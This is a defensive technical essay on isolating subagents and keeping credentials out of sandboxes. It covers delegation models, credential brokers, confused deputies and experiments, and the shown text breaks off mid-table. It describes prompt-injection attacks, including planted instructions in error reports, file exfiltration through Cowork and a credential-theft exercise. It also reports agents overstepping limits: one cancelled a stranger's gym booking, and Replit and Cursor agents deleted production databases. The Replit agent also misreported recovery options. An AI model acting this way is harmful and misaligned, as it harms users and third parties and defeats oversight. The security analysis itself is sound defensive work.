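Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, set out formally what a chain should guarantee. They model it as a tree with the orchestrator, a₀, at the root. Every other agent has exactly one parent and a role, such as retrieval or verification. For a parent a and its child b, the conditions on resources and memory are:

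- Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)). Here ρ(b) is the child's role, and τ gives the tools and services that the role may use.
- m(b) ⊆ m(a), m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) or m(b) = ∅, depending on whether the child should inherit all, part or none of its parent's memory m(a). The parent selects the part σ(a, b).

The condition on termination applies to any two agents a and b:

- Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀). An agent may stop another only if its capabilities κ(a) include stopping agents, and it is either the other's parent or the orchestrator. E is the set of parent–child pairs.

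The resource condition does not depend on the parent, so it alone would let a child do more than its parent whenever the child's role allowed it. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a central registry that prevents a parent from granting permissions it does not hold and fixes the child's permissions when the child starts. Roles are still broader than tasks. For example, a "test repairer" role might cover every test in the company when the task involves only one.

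Separate sandboxes can enforce much of this, but not all of it. They can keep a subagent away from files and services outside its role. They can also hide the parent's notes and transcripts, but not whatever the harness copies into the subagent's instructions. A separate process list prevents one subagent from killing another's processes directly, but the harness's command for stopping tasks works from outside the sandbox, so it needs its own check.

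Memory can also go out of date. A child receives the parent's memory as it was when the child started, so if the user later tells the orchestrator to leave the rounding code alone, the test repairer will not receive that instruction. Cai and colleagues suggest that the parent record each item it withdraws in a shared log, and that the child check the log before relying on any item. The harness would have to make that check, since a model could skip it.

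The formal model doesn't cover concurrency or communication between agents, so a chain could satisfy all of the model's conditions and still cause damage through what one agent passes to another.

### What crosses the boundary

A subagent's effects include whatever other agents do because of its output. In the worst case:

Effects(b) ⊆ Reach(b) ∪ Reach(a₁) ∪ … ∪ Reach(aₖ)

Reach(b) is what subagent b can change directly, and a₁ to aₖ are the agents, automatic build systems, and people that act on its output, whether they receive it directly or through another agent. Suppose the test repairer cannot reach the database but the orchestrator can. If the orchestrator runs a script that the test repairer wrote, the test repairer can affect the database through that script.

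This happens most easily through shared folders. All eight of Commey's attacks that planted files for outside programs to run later succeeded against a command sandbox. An operator can reduce the risk by letting only one agent write to each shared folder, or by having agents return their changes as patches, as in Ghosh's sandbox.

Agents can also damage each other's work by accident when they write to the same file. Li and colleagues found that only Claude Code's file-writing tool refused to overwrite a file that had changed since the agent read it. Shell commands overwrote such changes in all three products. But when a real model was in charge, the other edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the model reread the file or appended to it. Lost edits may therefore be rare in simple cases, but whether they occur depends on how the model edits files.

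Even without a shared folder, a subagent still sends a report to its parent. The harness usually attaches a label showing which agent wrote the report. Li and colleagues had a subagent put a forged label inside its report. Claude Code rewrote the forgery, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a data format that keeps its text separate from the real label. Codex CLI passed the report on unchanged, so the parent could not tell the forged label from a real one. Li and colleagues did not test whether a forged label changes what the parent does.

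Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode inserts the results of background subagents into the parent's conversation as simulated user messages, so the parent could mistake a subagent's suggestion for an instruction from the user.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, text that an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input in the next session with all three products. A note in the user's general memory file loaded in every project, and deleting the file left a copy in the session transcript. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more between sessions, because an instruction planted in memory reloads every time the agent starts. Erasing a subagent's sandbox after the task does not remove such an instruction if the memory folder is mounted from outside and survives.

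Transcripts also belong outside every subagent's sandbox, because a subagent with write access to the orchestrator's transcript could forge the user's consent. When Li and colleagues added a correctly formatted forged entry to a saved session, all three products loaded it as a user message on resuming, in all 24 runs.

### How far to trust a subagent's report

Anthropic sees both a benefit and a danger in having subagents read untrusted content. The benefit is that a subagent can return structured facts, so the orchestrator never sees the raw text. In the billing example, the orchestrator could learn which test is failing without reading any customer's error report.

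The orchestrator may trust the report more than the original text because the report came from one of its own subagents. An instruction planted in an error report would then gain authority when the report reader passed it on.

The protection this arrangement gives depends largely on the format of the report. A program outside the model can check that a report contains the name of an existing test, a file and a line number, and reject anything else. It cannot check a paragraph of advice this way. Even a well-formed report can be false and lead the test repairer to the wrong test, so the orchestrator should treat it as cautiously as any other tool output.

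*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, a design that limits what passes in both directions between the user's long-lived agent and outside services. The long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with those services directly. When the user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, a *data minimiser* selects only the details needed for the booking. A new, short-lived agent receives those details and contacts the flight and hotel services. A firewall checks every message to and from these services against fixed formats and rules, and a filter cleans the result before the long-lived agent receives it. The short-lived agent then ends.

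If a compromised hotel service asks for the user's social security number, the short-lived agent cannot reveal it, because the agent never received it. Any malicious instruction the agent picked up also disappears when the agent shuts down, unless the instruction gets through the filter in the agent's result.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with planted instructions, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the benchmark's four task groups, attackers achieved their goal in an average of 44% of cases with no defence and 4.3% with AgentSandbox. (The paper's text gives 58.84% for the undefended agent, but that is the average share of tasks completed under attack.) Without an attack, agents completed 84% of tasks with no defence and 82% with AgentSandbox.

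This is encouraging but preliminary, because the main comparison used one style of attack on a model that is now old. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from using short-lived agents. A much simpler defence, removing the tools a task did not need, cut the attack rate to 8.9%, though the agents then completed only 71% of tasks when not under attack. The data minimiser is also a weak point, because its policy consists of prompts that the system keeps adjusting. A mistake there could give the short-lived agent data it should not have, leaving only the firewall's fixed rules as protection.

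### What separate sandboxes cost

Start-up time is rarely the main obstacle. Starting 20 sandboxes one after another takes about 48 seconds, even at the slowest figure in the earlier comparison, about 2.4 seconds each. Memory can be a tighter limit. *Quark* measured an overhead of 184 MB per sandbox for Kata Containers, so 20 sandboxes running at once need an extra 3.7 GB before counting the agents' own programs.

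Copying files causes subtler problems. Claude Code can give a subagent its own copy of the repository, called a *worktree*. Anthropic explains that, unless configured otherwise, this copy starts from the project's default branch rather than the parent's current version. If the orchestrator has already changed the billing code on another branch, the test repairer may fix a test against the old code, and someone has to reconcile the two versions. Also, worktrees mainly keep edits separate. Claude Code's documented checks on them cover the working directory and commands that use git, so an operator still needs the operating system to limit file access.

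Subagents in separate sandboxes can't share resources such as installed packages or a running test server, although mounting a read-only package cache in every sandbox restores some of this sharing. Separating their memory can also mean repeating computation. Barbaste and colleagues describe how Claude Code can pass the parent's system prompt unchanged to a subagent so that the model provider can reuse earlier computation. A subagent with narrower instructions loses that benefit, although its shorter context may make up for it.

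One shared sandbox is enough when every agent needs roughly the same files, network addresses and credentials, and none reads less trustworthy material than the others. For example, three subagents searching the same code for the cause of a bug, with read-only access and no credentials, gain little from separate sandboxes. Separate sandboxes are worth the trouble when one subagent reads untrusted content, holds a credential the others do not need, or checks another's work. A check is of little use if the agent being checked can change the checker's tests or notes.

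Some products let the operator choose. OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, can use one container for each agent, one for each session, or one for all sandboxed sessions. If all sandboxed sessions share one container, OpenClaw ignores container settings written for individual agents, so a narrow policy for one subagent has no effect.

### The billing chain

The billing chain calls for separate sandboxes, because the report reader handles text from strangers and only the test repairer should push code. With each agent's whole process inside its own sandbox, the limits might be:

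| Agent | Files | Network, besides the model provider | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Its own notes | None | Instructions for each subagent |
| Report reader | Error reports, read only | None | Test name, file, line number |
| Record checker | None | One database | The invoice total |
| Test repairer | A copy of the billing repository | Code host, package registry | The pushed fix and a short summary |

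The orchestrator should not start these sandboxes itself, because an agent that can create a sandbox with any settings can give its subagents more access than it has. A small launcher program outside all the sandboxes can start them instead. The orchestrator sends the launcher a role name and the task instructions, and the launcher applies the policy that the operator wrote for that role.

A planted instruction in an error report can still do some harm. If it leads the report reader to name the wrong test, the test repairer may change working code and push the change to the billing repository. But the report reader can no longer push code or query the database itself.

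Suppose the credentials in the chain open all 12 repositories and the one database that the record checker uses. In a shared sandbox where all three subagents can use those credentials, each can reach 13 targets, for a total of 39 combinations of subagent and target. Separate sandboxes reduce the total to 13, of which the work needs only 2. The other 11 are the repositories on the same host as the billing code, which the test repairer can still reach as long as its credential opens all 12.

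## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The test repairer in the billing chain needs a credential to push its fix, and the simplest arrangement is to put one in its sandbox. Any program in the sandbox can then copy it. Many services use *bearer* credentials, which work for whoever presents them, so a copy works from any computer until it expires or someone cancels it. A *credential broker* avoids this problem by running outside the sandbox, where it holds the credentials and uses them for requests from inside.

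### How credentials get into a sandbox

Programs often receive keys through *environment variables*, named values that a program normally passes to every program it starts. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that many agent frameworks tell developers to keep keys there unencrypted. If a developer starts an agent from a shell that holds a key, the agent's commands, the test runner and every package the tests load can all get a copy.

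File limits do not remove these copies. According to *Claude Code Sandboxing*, an independent guide, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the full environment by default. The billing policy shown earlier would therefore hide the home folder but not a token in an environment variable. The guide describes settings that block a chosen credential or replace it with a placeholder.

Credentials are also stored in files, and mounting a folder read-only does not protect them because an agent can still read and copy them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 keys in one agent's shell start-up file. On two machines, any user could read the configuration file that held all of the agent's credentials.

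A cloud machine often has its own credentials. Programs on the machine can request them from the *metadata service* at a fixed network address, so there may be no file or variable to hide. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, point out that a list of permitted hostnames can miss this route because a permitted hostname can lead to the metadata address. The host should therefore check the numerical address and connect to that same address, as Ghosh's sandbox does.

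Users sometimes paste a key into the conversation. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error reports as places the key can then end up. In a delegation chain, the orchestrator may also copy the key into a subagent's instructions.

### The exercise with 24 thefts in 25 attempts

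In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, described earlier, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt told it to read `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's cloud tools keep keys, and to encode the contents before sending them. Every attempt used the same prompt, so the result is not a general success rate for such attacks.

Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same with that script. It also says that limits on files and on *egress* (network traffic leaving the sandbox) would have worked. The table compares these two kinds of limit with some others.

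| Limit | Would it have stopped the theft? |
|---|---|
| Hiding the credentials folder | Yes |
| Blocking all but a few outside addresses | Yes, unless the attacker could receive data through a permitted one |
| Making the folder read-only | No |
| A classifier looking for actions the user did not request | Probably not, because the request was in the user's own prompt |
| Keeping the keys with a broker | Yes, because the file would not contain them |

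Hiding a folder protects credentials only if the operator knows where they are, and it also stops the agent from using them for legitimate work. A broker lets the agent use a credential without reading it.

### Stealing a credential and misusing it

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker who controls an agent can succeed. In *extraction*, the attacker obtains the credential, or something derived from it that the service also accepts, for example by having the test repairer copy the code host's token. In *misuse*, the attacker gets the service to carry out an operation the user did not authorise. The test repairer could do this by getting the broker to push to the wrong repository, even though the token never leaves the broker.

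The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance appears to have involved both. According to Hegelich and colleagues, the attackers took a token for deploying containers, then reached the service that signs transactions and used it to authorise 50 of them.

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents extraction by programs inside it. Preventing misuse depends on which requests the broker accepts.

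### One request through a proxy

A broker can be a proxy that adds credentials to outgoing requests. Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, handles git this way. If the test repairer ran there and pushed its fix, the request would go through these steps:

1. The proxy identifies the caller. Git inside the sandbox presents a limited credential that Anthropic built for this purpose, and the proxy verifies it.
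2. The proxy checks the host and the operation. It reads the git traffic and confirms, for example, that the push goes to the configured branch. It refuses anything else before the real token comes into play.
3. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token.
4. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub, and the reply returns to the sandbox.
5. The system logs the operation. Anthropic keeps such logs for all its cloud environments.

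The log should record the caller, the operation and the decision, but not the token. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing credentials from logs because they could be stolen from there.

A proxy should also replace or reject any credential that the sandbox supplies. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a key to their own account and have the agent send files to it. To prevent this, Cowork's proxy accepts only its own session token for Anthropic's services. The proxy described in Docker's *Manage credentials* overwrites the authentication header, the part of a web request that carries the credential.

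Brokers differ most in how closely they check the operation. The vault in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, can restrict a key to up to 16 hosts, but not to specific paths on those hosts. The vault's rule for a code host key would therefore apply equally to a push to the billing repository and the deletion of another repository.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a much stricter broker. The agent requests permission for a narrow kind of call, such as sending data to one path on one host in a set format. If the broker's policy allows this, the agent gets a *handle*, a reference that works only within its own session and connection. For each call, the broker checks that the handle is still valid and within its quota, and that the call is recent and not a repeat. It then compares the method, host, path, size and contents with what it granted. This broker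 takes more work to set up because somebody has to specify the permitted calls.

### Why encryption complicates this

Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts a request from the program to the service. A proxy in between can see which host the program is contacting, but it cannot add a credential to the request or read it to distinguish a push from a deletion.

Claude Code's built-in proxy works at this level by default. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks the requested hostname but does not decrypt the traffic. The program supplies that hostname, so it may be able to name a permitted host but reach a different one on the same infrastructure, a trick known as *domain fronting*.

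A *TLS-terminating proxy* decrypts each request, checks or changes it, and encrypts it again for the real service. Anthropic lists what this requires:

- The proxy has to run outside the agent's container.
- The operator has to install the proxy's certificate authority in the sandbox, so that programs there accept the certificates it issues in place of the real service's.
- The sandbox's traffic has to go through the proxy. Some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, including the `fetch` function in Node.js by default, so the operator may need to redirect their traffic at the network level.

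The certificate authority's private key must stay outside the sandbox, or a program inside could impersonate any service to the other programs there. The proxy also has access to all the traffic it decrypts, including customer data, so it needs at least as much protection as the credentials.

An operator can avoid decrypting a program's traffic if the program lets its user choose the service's address. The program then sends its request to the broker, which adds the credential and opens its own encrypted connection to the real service. Claude Code has such a setting for calls to the model. For other services, a tool server can make the connection instead.

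### A tool server that makes the call

A tool server outside the sandbox can offer the subagent a specific operation instead of a network route. For the billing test, it could offer one tool that pushes a given change to the billing repository. The subagent supplies the change, and the server chooses the address, adds the credential and makes the call. The encrypted connection starts at the server, so no proxy has to decrypt it.

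The protection depends on how narrow the tool is. A tool that accepts any git command lets the subagent do almost anything the token permits, and a flaw in the server could expose the token itself. The server also needs its own sandbox, since it may otherwise have access to far more of the host than the subagent does.

Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. Their broker checks the machine's identity and compares the command with an approved template, then runs the command itself. A common alternative lets the agent request signatures from a program that holds the key. This keeps the key secret, but the agent can still log in wherever the key works.

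Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes moving credentials out of the sandbox. In the original design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to get the access tokens. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but thought this would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. It decided instead to make the tokens unreachable from the sandbox.

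Claude now calls tool servers through a proxy that receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and contacts the service, so even the harness never has the credential. For command-line tools, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes putting a placeholder in an environment variable. The tool sends the placeholder as its key, and the system substitutes the real key at the network boundary, only in requests to permitted domains.

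Git works differently in this service. Anthropic uses the repository's token to clone the repository when the sandbox starts, then builds the token into the connection git uses from then on. Anyone adopting this approach should check where the token ends up, because git normally stores a connection's address, including any embedded token, in a plain text file inside the repository.

### Approval for a single operation

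A proxy or tool server usually follows rules set in advance. SUDP, short for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, instead ties the use of a credential to an operation that the user has approved. The credential stays with a broker, which Yu and colleagues call the custodian. Suppose a subagent wants to refund $40 to one customer:

1. The subagent makes its usual call with a reference in place of the credential. The system turns the call into a precise description of the operation, o = (act, bind, valid). Here *act* covers the action, the credential and details such as the amount, *bind* names who may use the approval and who receives any exported secret, and *valid* sets an expiry time and a number of uses.
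2. The custodian creates a random value r that works only once. The user's own device displays the operation.
3. If the user approves, a passkey (a login key held on a phone or security key) signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)). H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of its input, and ‖ joins values together. The label marks the signature's purpose. The same passkey action produces a key that unlocks the stored credential.
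4. The custodian calculates β again from the operation it received and checks the signature. If they match, it unlocks the credential, makes the call and returns only the result.

If the subagent changed the refund to $5,000 after the approval, β would change and the signature would no longer match. The unlocking key comes from the user's passkey, so someone who stole the custodian's stored data could not read the credentials in it, but an attacker who controlled the custodian while it was making a call could read them.

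The guarantee holds only if the description is complete. If it leaves out the customer number, the subagent could obtain approval for one customer and refund another. The device must also show every relevant detail to the user.

The calculations take little time. In a test on one machine, a call took 1.21 ms with the protocol and 0.45 ms without it. The test used a software passkey and left out the time a person needs to read and decide, which would usually be far longer.

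Human attention is a harder limit. SUDP executes whatever the user signs, and users may approve its requests as readily as they approve Claude Code's permission prompts. For frequent low-risk calls, the user can sign a *standing grant*, which permits repeated use until it expires, but a broad grant brings back much of the risk of misuse. A workable compromise is to use standing grants for calls to the model provider and a separate approval for each refund or deletion.

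Yu and colleagues also compare SUDP with existing systems, using their own criteria. They find that vaults and proxies protect the credential to varying degrees but do not tie its use to an operation the user approved. Several protocols for delegating authority to agents do more to record who authorised what, but leave a reusable credential with the agent. The criteria favour SUDP, but the difference between the two groups of existing systems is real.

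### Two more designs

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine gets a single-session token with narrower permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token to stop a misbehaving agent without affecting the user's own login.

Maiti puts the broker in a *sidecar*, a second container that runs next to the agent's. The agent sends its requests to a local address, and the sidecar adds the key, forwards them to the model provider and returns the answers. The sidecar also limits how often the agent can call, where requests may go and how large they can be.

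Maiti's abstract presents this as part of a deployed architecture, but the paper's history of the machines lists the sidecar only in the setup the company was migrating to. The existing machines still kept credentials in files with restricted permissions. The audit results therefore show why the company wanted a broker but do not test it. The planned network rules also let the security audit agent reach the metadata service, so it might still obtain the machine's own cloud credentials.

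| Design | What the sandbox holds | Where the real credential is | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web (git) | A limited credential for the proxy | Outside, with the git proxy | Caller, repository, branch |
| Managed Agents (tool servers) | No service credential | Vault | Session, server address |
| Managed Agents (command-line tools) | A placeholder | Vault | Hostname |
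| Cowork | A session token | Host's keychain | For Anthropic's services, that the request carries the session token |
| Healthcare sidecar | No service credential | Neighbouring container | Destination, rate, size |

### What a broker prevents and what it leaves possible

A subagent cannot copy a credential held by a properly isolated broker, so neither it nor an attacker can use the credential after the run. Any session token left in the sandbox should stop working when the run ends. A broker also makes it easier to withdraw access during a run. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, replacing or deleting a credential in Managed Agents takes effect in running sessions without a restart.

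Kenney and colleagues tested whether sandboxed code could find credentials held by a broker that their company, Corvic AI, sells. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, but the code found no credential in the 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. The metadata services of two cloud providers did not respond, and three websites that send back whatever they receive showed no credential.

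All 16 checks passed, but the vendor ran this small test itself and left out redirects and manipulated name lookups. Separately, the broker put a key in the wrong part of a request to another service, and the call failed without exposing the key.

A credential can still enter the sandbox in the broker's reply. If the broker's token can be used to create new access tokens, the subagent can request one and read it in the reply. The new token may keep working after the run, so the broker should refuse such operations or remove the token from the reply.

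During the run, every operation that the broker will perform remains available to the subagent. For a subagent b:

Available(b) = ⋃ (Permits(c) ∩ Accepts(b, c)), taken over every credential c that the broker uses for b

Permits(c) is the set of actions the service allows with credential c, and Accepts(b, c) is the set of actions the broker lets subagent b request with it, which should be empty after the run. If the billing token gives write access to 12 repositories and the broker checks only the host, the subagent can change all 12 during the run. If the broker also checks the repository and branch, the subagent can change only one branch of one repository, though it could still push a version with the failing test deleted.

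Kenney and colleagues' risk ratings reflect this difference. On a scale up to 25, they lowered their rating for an agent finding credentials in its environment from 20 to 4, but their rating for a credential with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the vendor's judgements, not measurements, but a vendor has little reason to understate what its product achieves.

A broker also gathers many credentials in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications, and it advised affected users to replace their keys. Ready-made brokers carry risks too. Anthropic lists LiteLLM among existing proxies that can add credentials, but Jin and colleagues cite it as a recent victim of a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with software before its users install it.

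### Telling subagents apart

Suppose the report reader, record checker and test repairer have separate sandboxes but share one broker. If the broker cannot tell which of them sent a request, it has to accept everything that any of them needs. Each subagent then has the authority of all three:

Available(b₁) = Available(b₂) = Available(b₃) = Needs(b₁) ∪ Needs(b₂) ∪ Needs(b₃)

Here Needs(bᵢ) is what the broker must accept for subagent bᵢ to do its job. The report reader could push code through the broker, and an instruction planted in a customer's error report could make it do so. The table counts the combinations of subagent and target, assuming as before that the credentials give access to 12 repositories and one database.

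| What the broker checks | Cannot tell subagents apart | Can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Host only | 39 | 13 |
| Host and exact target | 6 | 2 |

With a broker that checks only the host and cannot identify the caller, the total is 39, the same as in a single shared sandbox.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains that all agents in a Managed Agents session share the sandbox, its files and the vault's credentials. An operator can still limit which tool servers each predefined agent uses. If only a research agent has the GitHub server, for example, the orchestrator cannot call it. But the orchestrator can also create subagents during the session. These get the orchestrator's tools and servers, and the operator cannot limit them separately. This feature is on by default, but operators can disable it.

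Limits on tool servers also do not cover credential placeholders in the shared sandbox. Any subagent that can run shell commands there could probably use a placeholder to make authenticated requests. Subagents that need different credentials should therefore run in separate sessions, each with its own vault.

The API key that starts sessions also needs protection. Anthropic warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can use any vault in that workspace when starting a session. A subagent that obtained such a key could start a session with credentials its own session never had.

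A broker should not rely on a name that the subagent puts in its request, because a subagent can write any name. More reliable ways to identify the caller include:

- A separate connection for each sandbox. The launcher described earlier can give each sandbox its own local *socket*, a channel between programs on the same machine. The broker then knows the caller from the socket on which a request arrives.
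- The operating system's record of the caller. CapSeal's broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system. This cannot separate subagents that run inside the same process.
- A separate token for each sandbox. This also works across machines, but one subagent could pass its token to another through a shared folder. Tying the token to one connection, as CapSeal does with its handles, prevents this.
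- A separate broker for each subagent. Maiti's sidecars come close, with one for each agent container, but several subagents in the same container would still look alike.

In the billing chain, the launcher can create four sockets and place one in each sandbox. The broker accepts calls to the model provider on every socket, but it accepts a lookup of the one invoice only from the record checker, and a push to one branch of the billing repository only from the test repairer. The package registry needs no credential in this example, so the ordinary proxy can handle it.

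These rules reduce the total to the 2 combinations that the work requires. But the token behind the broker still gives access to 12 repositories, so a mistake in the rule for the test repairer could expose the other 11.

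## Damage through permitted channels while the sandbox holds

A credential broker uses its own authority to carry out other programs' requests. If it carries out a request that exceeds the sender's authority, it becomes a *confused deputy*. This can happen while the sandbox enforces all its rules, because the request arrives over a connection that the operator opened on purpose.

### The compiler and the billing file

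Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected system folder. The compiler also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing records file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

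Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns this into a formal definition. A privilege (o, r) is the right to carry out operation o on resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that a person or program p has. A confused deputy exists when there are a requester U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends D a request
4. as a consequence of the request, D carries out (o, r)

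Suppose the report reader in the billing chain has no authority to push code but asks a shared broker to do it. The broker has a token that allows the push, and it pushes because the report reader asked. All four conditions hold, provided Priv(U) means the subagent's delegated authority. If Priv(U) meant everything the subagent can get done, the broker's lax rule would give the subagent the privilege, and the definition would not cover this case.

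Gallo proves that confused deputies are possible whenever a program may use any credential it holds, regardless of where the request came from. A broker that chooses a credential by hostname alone works this way. In a capability system, Hardy's user would have had to pass the compiler a handle that opens the output file, not just its name, and would have had no such handle for the billing file.

The report reader can be a deputy too. A stranger who cannot contact the broker can plant an instruction in an error report, and the report reader can pass it on. The instruction then passes through two deputies, and the broker can identify only the second.

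### How a read-only task becomes a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which authority grows as a task moves between agents:

1. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading.
2. The orchestrator opens a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for an action, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this on to a finance subagent, without the restriction to reading.
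5. A payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service verifies the caller, but has no way to tell that the instruction came from an email.

Hardy's compiler would overwrite the billing file whenever a user entered its name, but a model follows a planted instruction only some of the time, so passing a few tests does not rule the problem out.

The paper compares six places where a check could run:

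| Place | What a check there can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Misses calls that take another route |
| Harness | The task, its steps and the handoffs | Works only within one framework |
| Wrapper around a tool | Arguments | Misses hidden side effects |
| Tool server or gateway | Operation, target, details in the credential | May lack the task and the source of the instruction |
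| Sandbox | Files, network, processes | Cannot judge the purpose of an action |
| The service itself | The record and the operation | Often has only the identity of the credential's holder |

Checks near the resource are harder to bypass than checks near the model but have less information about the task. In the invoice example, the harness could have carried the read-only limit over to the finance subagent at step 4. A read-only credential would have made the payment fail at step 5. A sandbox would have detected only a connection to a permitted host.

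A complete check would need a great deal of context. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same command to delete a file can be a legitimate clean-up or an attack, depending on who asked for it and why. Some of this context is easy to look up, such as which user may access which calendar. Establishing which piece of text led the model to act is much harder, because nothing records this and a check has to infer it from the model's behaviour. Siu and colleagues specify what an ideal check would have to determine, without claiming that anyone can build one.

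### A stranger's place on a waiting list

According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man's AI assistant found a flaw in a gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that customers could cancel each other's reservations and removed a stranger from the list. PBS reports that the man moved up one place.

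In its log, which CoSAI quotes, the assistant described the removal as a test of the flaw, but it affected a real person's booking. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, noted a day after the first news report that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026).

The booking system was the deputy by Gallo's definition. The man had no right to remove a stranger, but the system had the power to do it and did so because his assistant requested it. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* points to the missing check on who owned a booking. Comparing two customer numbers would have prevented this, whatever the agent's goal.

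A list of permitted hosts on the user's side could not have helped, because the agent needed the gym's host to book anything. A tool server could have helped if its only cancellation tool looked up the user's own bookings and could not cancel any others. Requiring the user's approval could also have helped, but only if he had noticed the problem and refused. ASD recommends human review of agent actions, particularly where they may affect other people.

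### Files sent to Anthropic's own address

Cowork calls the model on Anthropic's servers, so its list of permitted hosts includes them. Someone outside the company reported a way to use this access to steal files. According to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

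Claude was the deputy because it could read the user's files and the attacker who wrote the malicious file could not. Keeping the user's credentials outside the sandbox did not prevent the theft, since the attacker supplied a different credential.

The proxy was the right place for a check, but the check had to verify whose key the request carried. The session-token check described earlier now does this. Anthropic put it in the user's virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

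Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on the list of permitted hosts as a grant of capabilities, because permitting a host permits every function the host offers. It had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. In Cowork's case, permission to call the model also allowed files to be uploaded to anybody's account.

### A production database during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing a programming agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. SFist (2025), which reproduces Lemkin's post, adds that the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

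The agent had write access to the production database and used it without permission. Nothing outside the model seems to have enforced the freeze or the instruction to show changes first. The incident was not a case of a confused deputy, because nobody had tricked the agent and Lemkin was entitled to delete his own database.

A check at the database connection would have stopped the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's chief executive said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". Replit now documents a design in which the agent can change only the development database and reads production data through a read-only copy.

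The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When the user publishes an app on Replit, changes to the structure of the development database also apply to production, so a column that the agent deleted in development can disappear from production along with its data. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a similar accident in April 2026, in which an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of a small company called PocketOS. Backups protect against an agent only if its credential can't delete them, and in this case the call to the cloud provider that deleted the database also deleted the backups.

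### An experiment with a sandbox and a mediator

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a strict sandbox that blocks the network while a program outside it sends approved requests. They gave a coding agent small tasks in a software project, some of which required uploading a report to an approved service. The attack versions added planted instructions to do something harmful as well, such as including a secret in the upload. The agent used one small Gemma 4 model running locally.

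The agent was allowed to read the secret, because real projects often require access to configuration files. To test whether the secret leaked, the researchers used a new random token in each run and searched for it in the data received by two test servers, only one of which was approved. They also checked whether protected files had changed. Neither check relied on the defences' own logs.

They compared five configurations:

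- **No defence.**
- **Guard.** A program checks each tool call before it runs. For uploads, it checks only the destination.
- **Sandbox.** The agent has no network access and cannot change protected files.
- **Guard, sandbox and mediator.** The mediator runs outside the sandbox and sends the uploads that the guard has approved.
- **The same with a line check.** The mediator refuses any upload that contains a complete line from a sensitive file.

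The first set had 7 attack tasks and 4 ordinary ones. Running each task twice in each of the five configurations gave 110 runs. A larger set, with 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones, gave 300.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs (110-run set) | Harmful attack runs (300-run set) | Ordinary runs completed (110-run set) | Ordinary runs completed (300-run set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
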